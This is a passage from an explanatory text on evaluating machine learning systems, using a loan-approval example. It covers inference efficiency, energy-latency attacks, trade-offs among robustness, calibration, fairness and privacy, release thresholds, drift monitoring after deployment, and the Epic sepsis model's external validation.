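The last row is power divided by throughput. By this measure, the new system is 11 times more efficient, a far larger advantage than in the September round. The two rounds used different models and software, and they also compared the systems differently. Endpoints measures how many people a system can serve at a given speed, and the older system can serve only a few. The exact ratio also depends on which loads NVIDIA measured. The GB300 was running somewhat faster than required, so it could probably have served a few more users, which would have narrowed the gap.

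The new system also made users wait twice as long for the first token. NVIDIA quotes the 90th percentile of that wait, while MLCommons charts the 99th on its *MLPerf Endpoints* results site. The two figures can differ widely, as they do for the lender's 10,000 requests.

### Unnecessary reasoning

Tokens per second is a poor measure of efficiency if many of the tokens are unnecessary. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with hard questions but can be wasted on easy ones. To measure the waste, a tester can take the questions that a model answers correctly with and without reasoning and calculate

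excess share = (tokens with reasoning − tokens without) / tokens with reasoning

Suppose the lender uses a language model to check whether 100 letters state the applicant's income. Without reasoning, the model writes 20 tokens per letter and gets 90 right. With reasoning, it writes 1,000 tokens per letter and gets all 100 right. For the 90 letters it gets right without reasoning, 980 of the 1,000 tokens are unnecessary, an excess share of 98%. At 50 tokens a second, each of those answers takes 20 seconds instead of 0.4.

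Turning reasoning off would save money but bring back ten errors. The lender could instead get a short answer first and use reasoning only when the model's confidence is low. If confidence were low on exactly the ten hard letters, the lender would need 12,000 tokens instead of 100,000. This saving depends on good calibration, because an overconfident model would skip the reasoning on some letters that need it.

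### Inputs designed to waste computation

An energy-latency attack makes a model slower or more expensive to run, often without changing its answers. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Shumailov and colleagues, who in 2020 introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a model do far more work than usual. In one demonstration, sponge examples slowed Microsoft Azure's translation service by a factor of 6,000. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes this slowdown as a rise from about one millisecond to several seconds. It also reports that energy use and running time rose roughly 30-fold for language models that the attacker could fully inspect.

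Later attacks target tasks such as translation, image captioning, speech recognition and object detection. The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists 19 attacks on models in use and six on training. Of the 19, ten require full knowledge of the model, six can carry over from a model the attacker knows to one they don't, and three have versions that need only black-box access. Keeping a model secret therefore makes a service harder to attack, but the Azure case shows that it does not make the service safe.

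Increases can also be too small for users to notice. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked spiking neural networks, which suit battery-powered sensors because their neurons use almost no energy when inactive. Changes tailored to each input multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 and left the predicted class unchanged in at least 98% of cases. Applying the same change to every input multiplied operations by 1.09 to 1.24, but this attack is more practical because the attacker computes the change only once. If the network accounted for all of a device's energy use, using 2.6 times as much energy would shorten battery life by 62%, and using 1.24 times as much would shorten it by 19%. The researchers estimated energy use from the number of operations and a chip's published energy use per operation.

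Tests on ordinary inputs are unlikely to find a sponge example. Suppose one in a million normal requests takes an extreme amount of time or energy to process. A test that replays 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, but an attacker who has found one can send it repeatedly. Testers therefore have to search for the worst case, as they do with evasion.

Cinà and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls part of the training can make a model use more energy on every input. The model stays accurate, so a customer who outsourced the training and checks only accuracy will accept it. The customer can detect the attack on ordinary inputs by measuring the model's energy use and comparing it with that of a clean model of the same design. A fixed energy limit is less reliable, because the attacker can tune the model to stay just below it. The attack removes the zeros that efficient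 chips skip to save energy, so at worst it cancels that saving. If skipping zeros halves a chip's energy use, the attack can at most double it.

### Limits on computation per request

The simplest defence is to stop any request that uses more than a fixed amount of computing time. If the limit is L seconds, an attacker who sends n requests can use at most n × L seconds. In the earlier example, five malicious requests used 300 seconds in total, and a one-second limit would have reduced that to five. The operator also has to restrict how many requests each user can send, because the time limit does not restrict n. The time limit also does not stop attacks that add a little computing time to every request.

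Such a limit can also cut off legitimate work. Kanter gives the example of a user who pastes in a whole dictionary and asks which word is the most common. A one-second limit would reject the 200 slow requests among the lender's 10,000. If those came from applicants with long credit histories, the lender would be turning away the people it has the most information about, many of them probably older.

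The lender could instead move any request that reaches one second to a separate queue, where it can finish without delaying the others. Those applicants would still get a decision, but the comparison website would not wait for it.

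## Trade-offs between properties and the decision to release

A one-second limit on computation protects the lender's service but turns away applicants with long credit histories. Many repairs have side effects like this, while others improve several properties at once. A team usually has to measure a repair's effects to find out which kind it is.

### Adversarial training, accuracy and calibration

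Adversarial training makes a model rely less on cues that an attacker can change, including cues that are useful when nobody is cheating. If the stated purpose of a loan predicts default among honest applicants, a model that ignores it is harder to manipulate but less accurate for those applicants.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained versions of the network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, three times each, and attacked them with AutoAttack:

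| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 0.28% | 4.72% |
| Adversarial | 86.99% | 61.88% | 7.67% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 43.29% | 0.79% |
| LiST, adjusted for more robustness | 76.93% | 53.04% | 1.17% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by six points and made calibration worse. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in accuracy when they compared 11 ImageNet models with adversarially trained counterparts in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* The adversarially trained models had lower average accuracy (74%, down from 82%) but kept more of it under two simple attacks (52%, up from 12%). Adversarial training also takes longer because the software has to attack the model at every step. It took about ten times as long in a 2023 study by Corso, Karamadian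 and colleagues.

Yet across all 326 models that Hesse and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones also tended to resist attacks better. This is consistent with the first result, because a large model can beat a small one on both measures even if adversarial training would reduce the accuracy of either. The evidence on calibration is more mixed. An earlier study found that adversarial training improved it, but in the 11 pairs it was slightly worse, which could be due to chance.

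LiST tries to produce robustness and calibration together. It limits how fast a network's raw scores f(x) can change as the input changes:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

With a small L, an attacker needs a larger change to alter the answer. If the correct class has the highest score, no change shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

can make the network wrong. Temperature scaling divides the scores by T, which shrinks the top and bottom of this fraction equally and leaves the distance unchanged. It can therefore repair calibration but not robustness. LiST instead adjusts the limit during training. After each pass through the data, it finds the best temperature T on a separate sample and sets

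new L = old L / T

An overconfident network has a T above 1, so its limit tightens, while an underconfident network's limit loosens. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, almost regardless of its starting value.

LiST had the best calibration in the comparison, but ordinary adversarial training was more accurate both with and without an attack. Chiron and colleagues also did not recalibrate the other models. Temperature scaling would probably have removed much of the adversarially trained model's 7.67% calibration error without changing any of its answers. LiST's clearer advantage is a proof that, for 34.5% of images, no change up to a length of 0.14 can make the network wrong, although the attacks in the table could make changes of up to 0.5.

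### Robustness that protects some classes more than others

An average can also hide which inputs a defence protects. A photograph of a cat needs only a small change to look like a dog to a network, while a car resembles fewer of the other classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, measured this for 22 models built to resist attack, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Each image gets a score that puts a lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter the answer:

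score = √(π/2) × max(confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class, 0)

Shah and colleagues averaged the scores within each class and measured the gap between the highest and lowest class averages. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps, which the researchers interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

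Their own results partly undercut that reading, since the gap grew largely because all the scores rose. The CIFAR-10 model with the lowest overall score, 0.086, had a gap of 0.127, and its weakest class scored 0.039. The model with the highest overall score, 0.526, had a gap of 0.319, but its weakest class scored 0.335, higher than the best class in the first model. Relative inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, fell from 0.218 to 0.105, and it mostly fell across the other models too.

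The ImageNet results are more concerning. The weakest of the 1,000 classes scored at most 0.009 in all five models, and zero in two of them. A user who cared about that class would have almost no guaranteed protection, regardless of the average score.

All 22 models were already robust, so this comparison can't show whether adversarial training creates the gaps. Hesse and colleagues tested 11 pairs that are better suited to that question. Adversarial training lowered their measure of balance between classes from 0.80 to 0.78, a small but statistically significant drop. Both studies compare kinds of object, such as cats and cars, so they don't establish that similar gaps would appear between groups of people.

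### Compression, privacy and small groups

Compression makes a model smaller and faster by removing parameters or storing them less precisely. Compression methods are usually designed to preserve average performance. A parameter that helps only with rare cases has little effect on the average, so it is a likely candidate for removal. This may be one reason compression can widen performance gaps between groups.

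An overall accuracy requirement does little to prevent this. Suppose the lender compresses its model and, like MLPerf, requires it to keep 99% of its original accuracy. The compressed model can make 92 more errors on the 10,000 test applicants and still pass. Group B's error rate rises from 14.4% to 15.3% if these errors are split between the two groups in proportion to their size, but to 19.0% if they all fall on group B. Overall accuracy is 91.1% in both cases, so the lender has to compare each group's errors before and after compression.

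Privacy protection can harm small groups more directly. The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates how each training example would change the parameters, which is called the example's gradient. It then shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise, so that no single person can influence the model much.

Examples from an underrepresented group often have longer gradients, because the model fits them less well. Say that gradients for group A have length 1 and those for group B length 4. Group B supplies a fifth of the examples but half of the total length:

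(0.2 × 4) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 50%

If DP-SGD clips every gradient to a norm of at most 1, group B's share falls to 20%, so the model learns much less from the people it serves worst. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives three sources of unequal harm for a simple network: clipping, imbalance in the data, and differences in how strongly the useful features appear in each group.

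In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed, using photographs of faces and tweets, that training a model with differential privacy reduces its accuracy more for underrepresented groups. Later experiments found this effect even with small imbalances between groups and weak privacy guarantees. A majority group can also lose more accuracy if its data are more complex. Very strong privacy protection sometimes narrows the gap, but only because the model's answers become more random for everyone.

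In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that DP-SGD had harmed fairness in earlier studies because researchers usually reused training settings chosen for ordinary models. When de Oliveira's team tuned the settings for DP-SGD, the harm seemed to disappear. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each. Tuning often improved the balance between performance and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the harm. The result also depended on the measure. On one income dataset, DP-SGD widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. De Oliveira and colleagues had measured AUC, while most earlier studies used accuracy, which may explain part of the disagreement.

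Tuning also reveals some information about the training data, which weakens the privacy guarantee. That guarantee was already loose in most of these experiments. Demelius and colleagues mainly used ε = 5, at which one person's record can make a result up to about 148 times more likely.

A method in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) gives groups more equal protection against privacy leaks. It slightly lowers accuracy and does not remove existing disparities between groups in the model's predictions. Researchers know less about how common fairness repairs affect the privacy of particular groups, which *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) identifies as a gap in the literature.

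### Do good properties come together?

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso and colleagues looked at many repairs at once. They tested 521 image models on three tasks from WILDS: identifying animals in photographs, classifying land use from satellites and finding tumours in tissue. Each model received five scores between 0 and 1:

- Accuracy on ordinary test images.
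- Robustness to distribution shift, the share of that accuracy that remained on shifted data.
- Robustness to attack, the share that remained under AutoAttack's four attacks.
- Calibration, equal to 1 − ECE / 0.5, averaged over ordinary and shifted data.
- Detection of foreign inputs, such as a satellite picture sent to the tumour model.

Corso and colleagues tested whether a model that did well on one measure would also do well on another. To remove the effect of the training technique, they grouped the models into seven techniques and subtracted each group's average from its models' scores. For most pairs of measures, the R² was below 0.2, so one score explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Calibration and robustness to shift rose together on all three tasks, and accuracy was weakly and negatively correlated with robustness to attack. Corso and colleagues connect the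 general lack of correlation to underspecification, since training for accuracy leaves the other properties largely undetermined.

Some techniques still improved several properties. The last column compares the best model made with each technique with the best ordinary model, using the plain average of the five scores:

| Technique | Main effects | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Combining up to five models | Improved everything except detection of foreign inputs | +0.12 |
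| Training on randomly altered images | Improved mainly calibration | about +0.08 |
| Starting from a large pre-trained model | Improved mainly shift robustness, calibration and detection | about +0.08 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration and left the other properties almost unchanged. Methods designed to make models work equally well across known subgroups had little consistent effect, even on the shifts they were meant to handle.

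These gains are probably somewhat overstated. A technique with more attempts has a better chance of producing one very good model, and each combined model was the most accurate of 50 candidates on validation data. The overall score also excludes fairness and efficiency, so it doesn't reflect the extra computation needed to run up to five models instead of one.

The study dates from 2023, and its models are well behind current ones. In the closest later counterpart, Hesse and colleagues measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Apart from calibration and model size, most of the properties improved together. Larger training sets helped with nearly all of them. Models trained first on unlabelled images and then fully on ImageNet were more accurate than ordinary ones (84% against 81%), kept more of their accuracy on drawings and other unusual images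 (73% against 58%) and treated classes slightly more evenly.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The earlier study subtracted the average for each technique, but Hesse and colleagues did not, so a technique that improves every property creates a correlation only in their data. With 326 models, a correlation of about 0.11 is statistically significant even though it explains only about 1% of the variance (R² ≈ 0.01). Choosing a better technique can improve several properties at once, but measuring one property of a finished model is a poor substitute for measuring the others.

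### Weighted scores and separate thresholds

A team with five or more test results needs a rule for turning them into a decision. One option is a weighted average. Suppose the lender has two candidate models and scores each from 0 to 1:

| | Robustness | Calibration | Fairness | Security | Efficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
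| Second model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first model has the highest average score, although most attacks on it succeed. Real rankings can also place a model highly despite a poor score on one property. Hesse and colleagues rank models by how many standard deviations they lie above the average, weighted across the nine properties. Their second-placed model has more than five times the calibration error of the third-placed one, but ranks higher mainly because it has a better balance between classes.

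Averaging makes sense when a gain in one property can make up for a loss in another. Computing bills and losses on bad loans are both in euros, so the lender can add them. But faster answers for everyone else don't make up for wrongly refusing an applicant, so a separate threshold for each property is safer for harms like that. If the lender required at least 0.7 on every property, only the second model would pass. Thresholds don't rank the models that pass, so a team can use them first to reject models and then use a weighted score to choose among the rest.

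### Many tests, many false alarms

Requiring a model to pass every test creates a statistical problem. Each test uses a finite sample, so a sound model will sometimes fail by bad luck. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of failing a sound model, the chance that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

The Holm-Bonferroni correction reduces this to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if the model were sound. With eight tests, the steps are:

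1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, the next with 0.05 / 7 = 0.00714, the next with 0.05 / 6 = 0.00833, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its limit. Only the tests before it count as failures.

If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.007 and 0.02, the model fails the first two tests. The third result would count as a failure on its own, but not after the correction.

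Correcting for multiple tests protects the developer from false alarms but misses more real faults, which may be the wrong priority for a dangerous system. A stricter team can assume that a model is unacceptable until there is evidence otherwise. Suppose release requires each of eight tests to rule out an unacceptable result at the 5% level. A model with one real fault then gets through only if the test for that fault is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time, so no correction is needed. However, sound models fail more often under this rule. If each test had a 90% chance of clearing a sound model and the tests were independent, all eight would clear it only 43% of the time.

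### From the ML Test Score to RISED

Release checklists are older than most of these statistical methods. The ML Test Score (Breck and colleagues, 2017) is a rubric for judging whether a machine learning system is ready for production. It covers infrastructure, data pipelines and the software that serves predictions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *RISED* that the rubric has no statistical tests of fairness or of calibration within groups.

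Under RISED, which was designed mainly for healthcare, a model must pass eight tests before release. They cover stability when inputs are recorded differently, performance across groups, sensitivity to the decision cut-off, and practical use, including speed. A further check compares predictions with patients' actual need for care, but it can't block a release because the result depends on how need is measured.

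For its three main statistical measures, RISED calculates a 95% confidence interval and gives one of three verdicts:

- Pass, if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold.
- Fail, if the whole interval is on the unacceptable side.
- Inconclusive, if the interval includes the threshold, in which case the team needs more test data.

The third verdict prevents a model from passing by default when the test is small. If 6% of decisions changed in a test on 1,500 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.8% to 7.2%. That range includes 5%, so the test would not show clearly whether the model met a 5% threshold.

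Bellibatlu and colleagues trained models on six public health datasets and applied the tests:

| Dataset and outcome | AUC | Decisions changed by altered inputs (limit 5%) | AUC gap between groups (limit 0.05) | Most decisions changed by moving the cut-off (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 1989 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| Hospital readmission, 1999–2008 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
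| Diabetes, 2023 | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| Diabetes, 2021–2023, with laboratory data | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| Heart disease, 2024 | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| Heart disease, 2024, telephone survey | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |

All six models passed the speed test, but none passed every test. The failures in the last two columns are less alarming than they look. The cut-off test moves the threshold from 50% to as low as 10% and as high as 90%, far more than most hospitals would. If a disease is uncommon and hard to predict, a well-calibrated model will give many patients a probability between 10% and 50%, and so fail the test. A badly overconfident model that gives everyone either 1% or 99% will pass, and correcting its probabilities could make it fail.

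The group test measures the gap between the best and worst AUC among all groups, so very small groups can dominate the result. In the 2024 heart disease data, two groups had about 14 and 26 people in the test set, and leaving them out reduced the gap from 0.328 to 0.221. The test also compares age groups with ethnic groups. A model that relies on age will rank people less well when they are all about the same age, which isn't necessarily unfair.

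Bellibatlu and colleagues list many limits themselves. They used simple noise and rescaled ages as stand-ins for real changes in medical records, tested no neural networks, and have not tried RISED with teams that deploy clinical systems. RISED does not test resistance to attack. The paper's account of its Holm-Bonferroni correction also contains an error. The null hypothesis is that too many decisions change, so a low p-value would be a reason to pass the model, but the paper reports a low p-value beside a failure. The confidence intervals don't have this problem and are the better guide.

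RISED advises rerunning every test after a repair, which is sound because repairs often interact. But each rerun gives a faulty model another chance to pass by luck. If a faulty model had a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one of ten equally faulty versions would pass is about 40%. A team that expects many rounds should reserve some test data for the final one.

### Who sets the thresholds?

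The defaults in RISED are starting values drawn from published conventions, and users can change them. Corso and colleagues set no thresholds because acceptable failure rates depend on the setting. Aviation rules can require fewer than one failure per billion hours, while doctors may accept a much higher rate if the alternative treatment is also risky.

The loan model's false positive rate is 5.3 points higher for group B than for group A, with an interval from 3.9 to 6.7 points. Under RISED's rule, the model fails if the lender allows a gap of 3 points and passes if it allows 7, while the result is inconclusive at 5. More data would narrow the interval, but the lender would still have to choose the limit.

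A stricter limit also has drawbacks, and they affect different people. As calculated earlier, the lender could lower group B's false positive rate to group A's by flagging fewer people in group B, with precision still at 60%. On the test data, the lender would turn away 87 fewer creditworthy applicants but miss 130 more defaulters. At €10,000 per loan, with nothing recovered, it would lose another €1.3 million, and 130 more people would have taken on debts they could not repay. These figures come from the tests, but someone still has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. It is better to decide before seeing the results, because a lender that sets its limit afterwards can always choose one the model already meets, such as 7.

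## Detecting failures after deployment

The lender can measure its model's response times and costs from the first request after deployment, and within days it can compare new applications with the test data. But it cannot count the model's errors until borrowers have had time to default, which may take a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, and in medicine it can last years.

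### Late and missing labels

The first labels to arrive are misleading when one outcome takes longer to confirm than the other. A borrower with a one-year loan can default in the second month, but the lender can't count the loan as repaid until the year is over. After three months, every loan with a known outcome is a default. The lender should therefore compare this year's loans with last year's at the same age, for example by the share of borrowers who missed a payment in their first three months.

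Other labels never arrive, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Suppose the lender refuses everyone the model flags. In a group like the test set, it would see the outcomes of only the 9,000 unflagged applicants, 8,600 of whom repay. Its records would be the same whether all 1,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, which would make the model's accuracy 96%, or none would have, which would make it 86%.

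One remedy is to approve a random 5% of flagged applicants, which here means 50 people. If 60% of them default, the lender can estimate the model's precision to within about 14 percentage points. With €10,000 loans and nothing recovered, the 30 defaults cost about €300,000, less the interest from the 20 borrowers who repay.

### Drift detection step by step

Because labels come late, teams watch for drift by comparing the model's inputs and predictions with a reference sample, often the test data or a recent period when the model worked well. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that runs every four hours. It compares each run with the past seven days to catch sudden changes, and the past seven days with the past 30 to catch slow ones. A sudden improvement also triggers an alert, because it is more likely to come from faulty data than from a real gain. Moving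 windows can still miss very slow drift, so teams should also keep a fixed reference.

The next step is to compute a statistic. A common choice in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a feature into bins and compares the share of new cases in each bin, a_i, with the reference share, e_i:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

Take the earlier example in which the lender's form switches to income before tax:

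| Monthly income | Reference | New applications | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,500 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| €1,500 to €2,500 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| €2,500 to €3,500 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Over €3,500 | 25% | 45% | 0.118 |

The total is 0.27. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift, so the monitoring software would raise an alert.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

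D = max |F_new(z) − F_reference(z)|

where F(z) is the share of cases at or below z. In the example, 50% of reference applicants but only 30% of new ones earn less than €2,500, so D is at least 0.20. With 10,000 reference cases and 1,000 new ones, chance alone produces a gap above 0.045 only about 5% of the time.

PSI and the KS test compare one feature at a time. A team can instead train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, then test it on held-out applications. If it does clearly better than guessing, the old and new applications differ, perhaps only in how their features combine. An engineer can read the applications it most confidently labels as new to see what has changed.

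The threshold determines how often the team gets false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that a team that checks calibration every day and alerts at p < 0.05 will almost certainly get false alarms within a year, with an average of 18 even if nothing changes. The paper proposes a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Small batches make false alarms more common. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 cases, on 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than one day, on average, with 250. This is partly because, with ten bins and a large reference sample, chance differences alone give an average PSI of about 9/n, where n is the batch size. That is about 0.18 for a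 batch of 50 and 0.04 for a batch of 250.

Singh's results for the KS test are harder to accept. At the 5% level, testing even a single feature should produce a false alarm on about 1.5 of the 30 days, but Singh reports 0.4 or fewer. Singh also concludes that correcting for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed tables are identical with and without the correction.

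Detectors also miss real shifts. In an early comparison, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered two image collections by adding noise, rotating pictures, removing examples of one class and so on. The best method applied KS tests to the model's output probabilities instead of to the images themselves:

| New images | Shifts detected by KS tests on model outputs | Shifts detected by an old-versus-new classifier |
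|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the best method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

### Drift alerts and real losses

A drift alert shows that the data have changed, but not that the model has become worse. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on another. Their detectors correctly found a shift, but the model's accuracy did not fall. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the simpler example of a feature that is random noise. A shift in that feature changes the data but should not affect performance.

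Large samples produce many such alerts. With a million cases on each side, the KS test treats a gap of only 0.002 as significant.

A model can also get worse without triggering an alert. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually changed the relation between one input and the outcome. The model's precision fell substantially, but Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two variables stayed far from significance. Solozobov tested a monitor by adding artificial shifts to a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. The monitor detected every shift that changed the inputs, but missed the concept shift that left them unchanged, which no test of the inputs alone could have detected.

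There is much less evidence from live systems. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which drift measures correlated only weakly with actual losses. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) found no association between the two, but its forecasting models performed well throughout, so there was little loss to detect.

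*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live production, and 45 had no formal evaluation. Drift alerts are an unreliable guide to lost performance, but with so few evaluations in production, it is unclear what share of them are false alarms in practice.

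### Estimating accuracy without labels

A team can instead estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If they are calibrated, average confidence equals accuracy. For a model with a 50% cut-off,

estimated accuracy = (1 / n) × Σ max(p_i, 1 − p_i)

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this separately for each predicted class, so a team can estimate precision in the same way.

The loan model's original forecasts (80% for flagged applicants, 2% for the rest) give an estimated accuracy of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 98% = 96.2%, about four points too high. The corrected forecasts of 60% and 4.4% give 92%, which matches the test.

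*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes two variants that rely less on perfect calibration. One takes the test accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence since the test. The other sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the test accuracy, such as 92% of cases for 92% accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is the estimated accuracy.

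All three methods fail when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose interest rates rise and 800 of the 9,000 unflagged borrowers default instead of 400. Accuracy falls to 88%, but the estimate stays at 92% because the applications, and therefore the model's probabilities, look the same as before.

A similar error would occur in the lender's new region, where the model was 84% accurate. The estimate would be 88% if the model flagged 200 of the 1,000 borrowers there and 92% if it flagged 112. Solozobov warns that such estimates tend to be too high when a team most needs them. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that no method can estimate accuracy consistently without assumptions about the shift.

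Leest and colleagues show how much those assumptions matter. Their model predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one simulation, users became less active. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for half of them. Recorded activity fell both times, but only the first change made users more likely to cancel. The team then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, in three ways. The table shows the average error of each estimate:

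| What really changed | Assuming nothing changed | Assuming the users changed | Assuming only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than reusing the old score. When both things changed, reusing the old score was the best of the three options.

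The lender faces the same problem when reported incomes rise. If applicants really earn more, fewer of them should default. If the form now asks for income before tax, applicants are as risky as before and the model will approve too many. The lender can't tell which has happened from the incomes alone, so it has to check whether the form changed. Leest and colleagues' method includes a similar check, using records of faults in the software that prepares the data.

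### Live signals for each kind of failure

The signals available before labels arrive differ between the five kinds of failure:

| Kind | Signal available without labels | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Drift in inputs or predictions, missing fields | A changed relation between inputs and default |
| Calibration | Average forecast, for comparison with later defaults | Miscalibration, until enough loans reach the end of their year |
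| Fairness | Approval rates by group, if the lender records groups | Unequal error rates, and every gap if it doesn't record groups |
| Security | Bursts of requests, many near-identical applications | Attackers who send a few ordinary-looking applications |
| Efficiency | Response time, memory, energy and cost | Rare inputs that nobody has sent yet |

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) adds two more signals for systems like the lender's. A rise in refusals or manual reviews can reveal a problem, but not one that grows slowly within the normal range. Growing disagreement among models can also reveal a problem, unless they all get worse in the same way.

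Naveed and colleagues found that input drift and operational measures such as response times and costs were among the properties monitored most often. Fairness received much less attention, and only two of the 94 sources covered concept shift.

Fairness is especially hard to monitor in lending. The lender refuses the good borrowers whom the model wrongly flags, so even after a year it can't compare false positive rates between groups unless it approves some flagged applicants. If it approved 50 of them at random, only about 18 would come from group B.

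Without group records, the lender may not notice a gap. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a week and group B's false positive rate rises from 8.8% to 13%. That adds about seven refusals to the usual weekly total of 100, which already varies by nine or ten through chance. Over several months the increase would become visible, but the lender still wouldn't know that the extra refusals were in group B.

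Attackers can go unnoticed if there are few of them. In the tampering test described earlier, a search found edits that would clear 350 of 1,000 flagged applicants. If all flagged applicants ran such a search, the refusal rate would drop from 10% to 6.5%, and the lender would notice. If one in ten did, it would drop to 9.65%, which is three or four fewer refusals a week. Solozobov notes that fraudsters also adapt their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. A better check is to verify the documents of a random sample of approved applicants, because an attacker can't avoid it by making an application look ordinary.

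### Shadow and staged releases

A team can limit the damage from a new model by introducing it gradually. In a shadow release, the new model processes live requests while the system still acts on the old one's outputs. The team can check the new model's speed and see where their outputs differ.

For the lender, a shadow release can test only the disagreements in which the old model approves an applicant the new one would have refused, because the lender eventually learns whether the loan was good. If the old model refuses an applicant the new one would have approved, no loan is made, so there is no outcome to check.

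A staged release, or canary release, gives the new model a small share of real decisions and raises that share as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and a fault crashes one in 500. The chance of seeing a crash on the first day is 18% if the new version receives 1% of the traffic, and 86% if it receives 10%. A staged release is therefore good at catching crashes and slow answers. It can't reveal within a few weeks that a new lending model approves worse loans, but it limits how many of those loans the lender makes in the meantime.

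### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the medical software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

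The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. By these figures the model was about 80% accurate, while a rule that never predicted sepsis would have been 93% accurate. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

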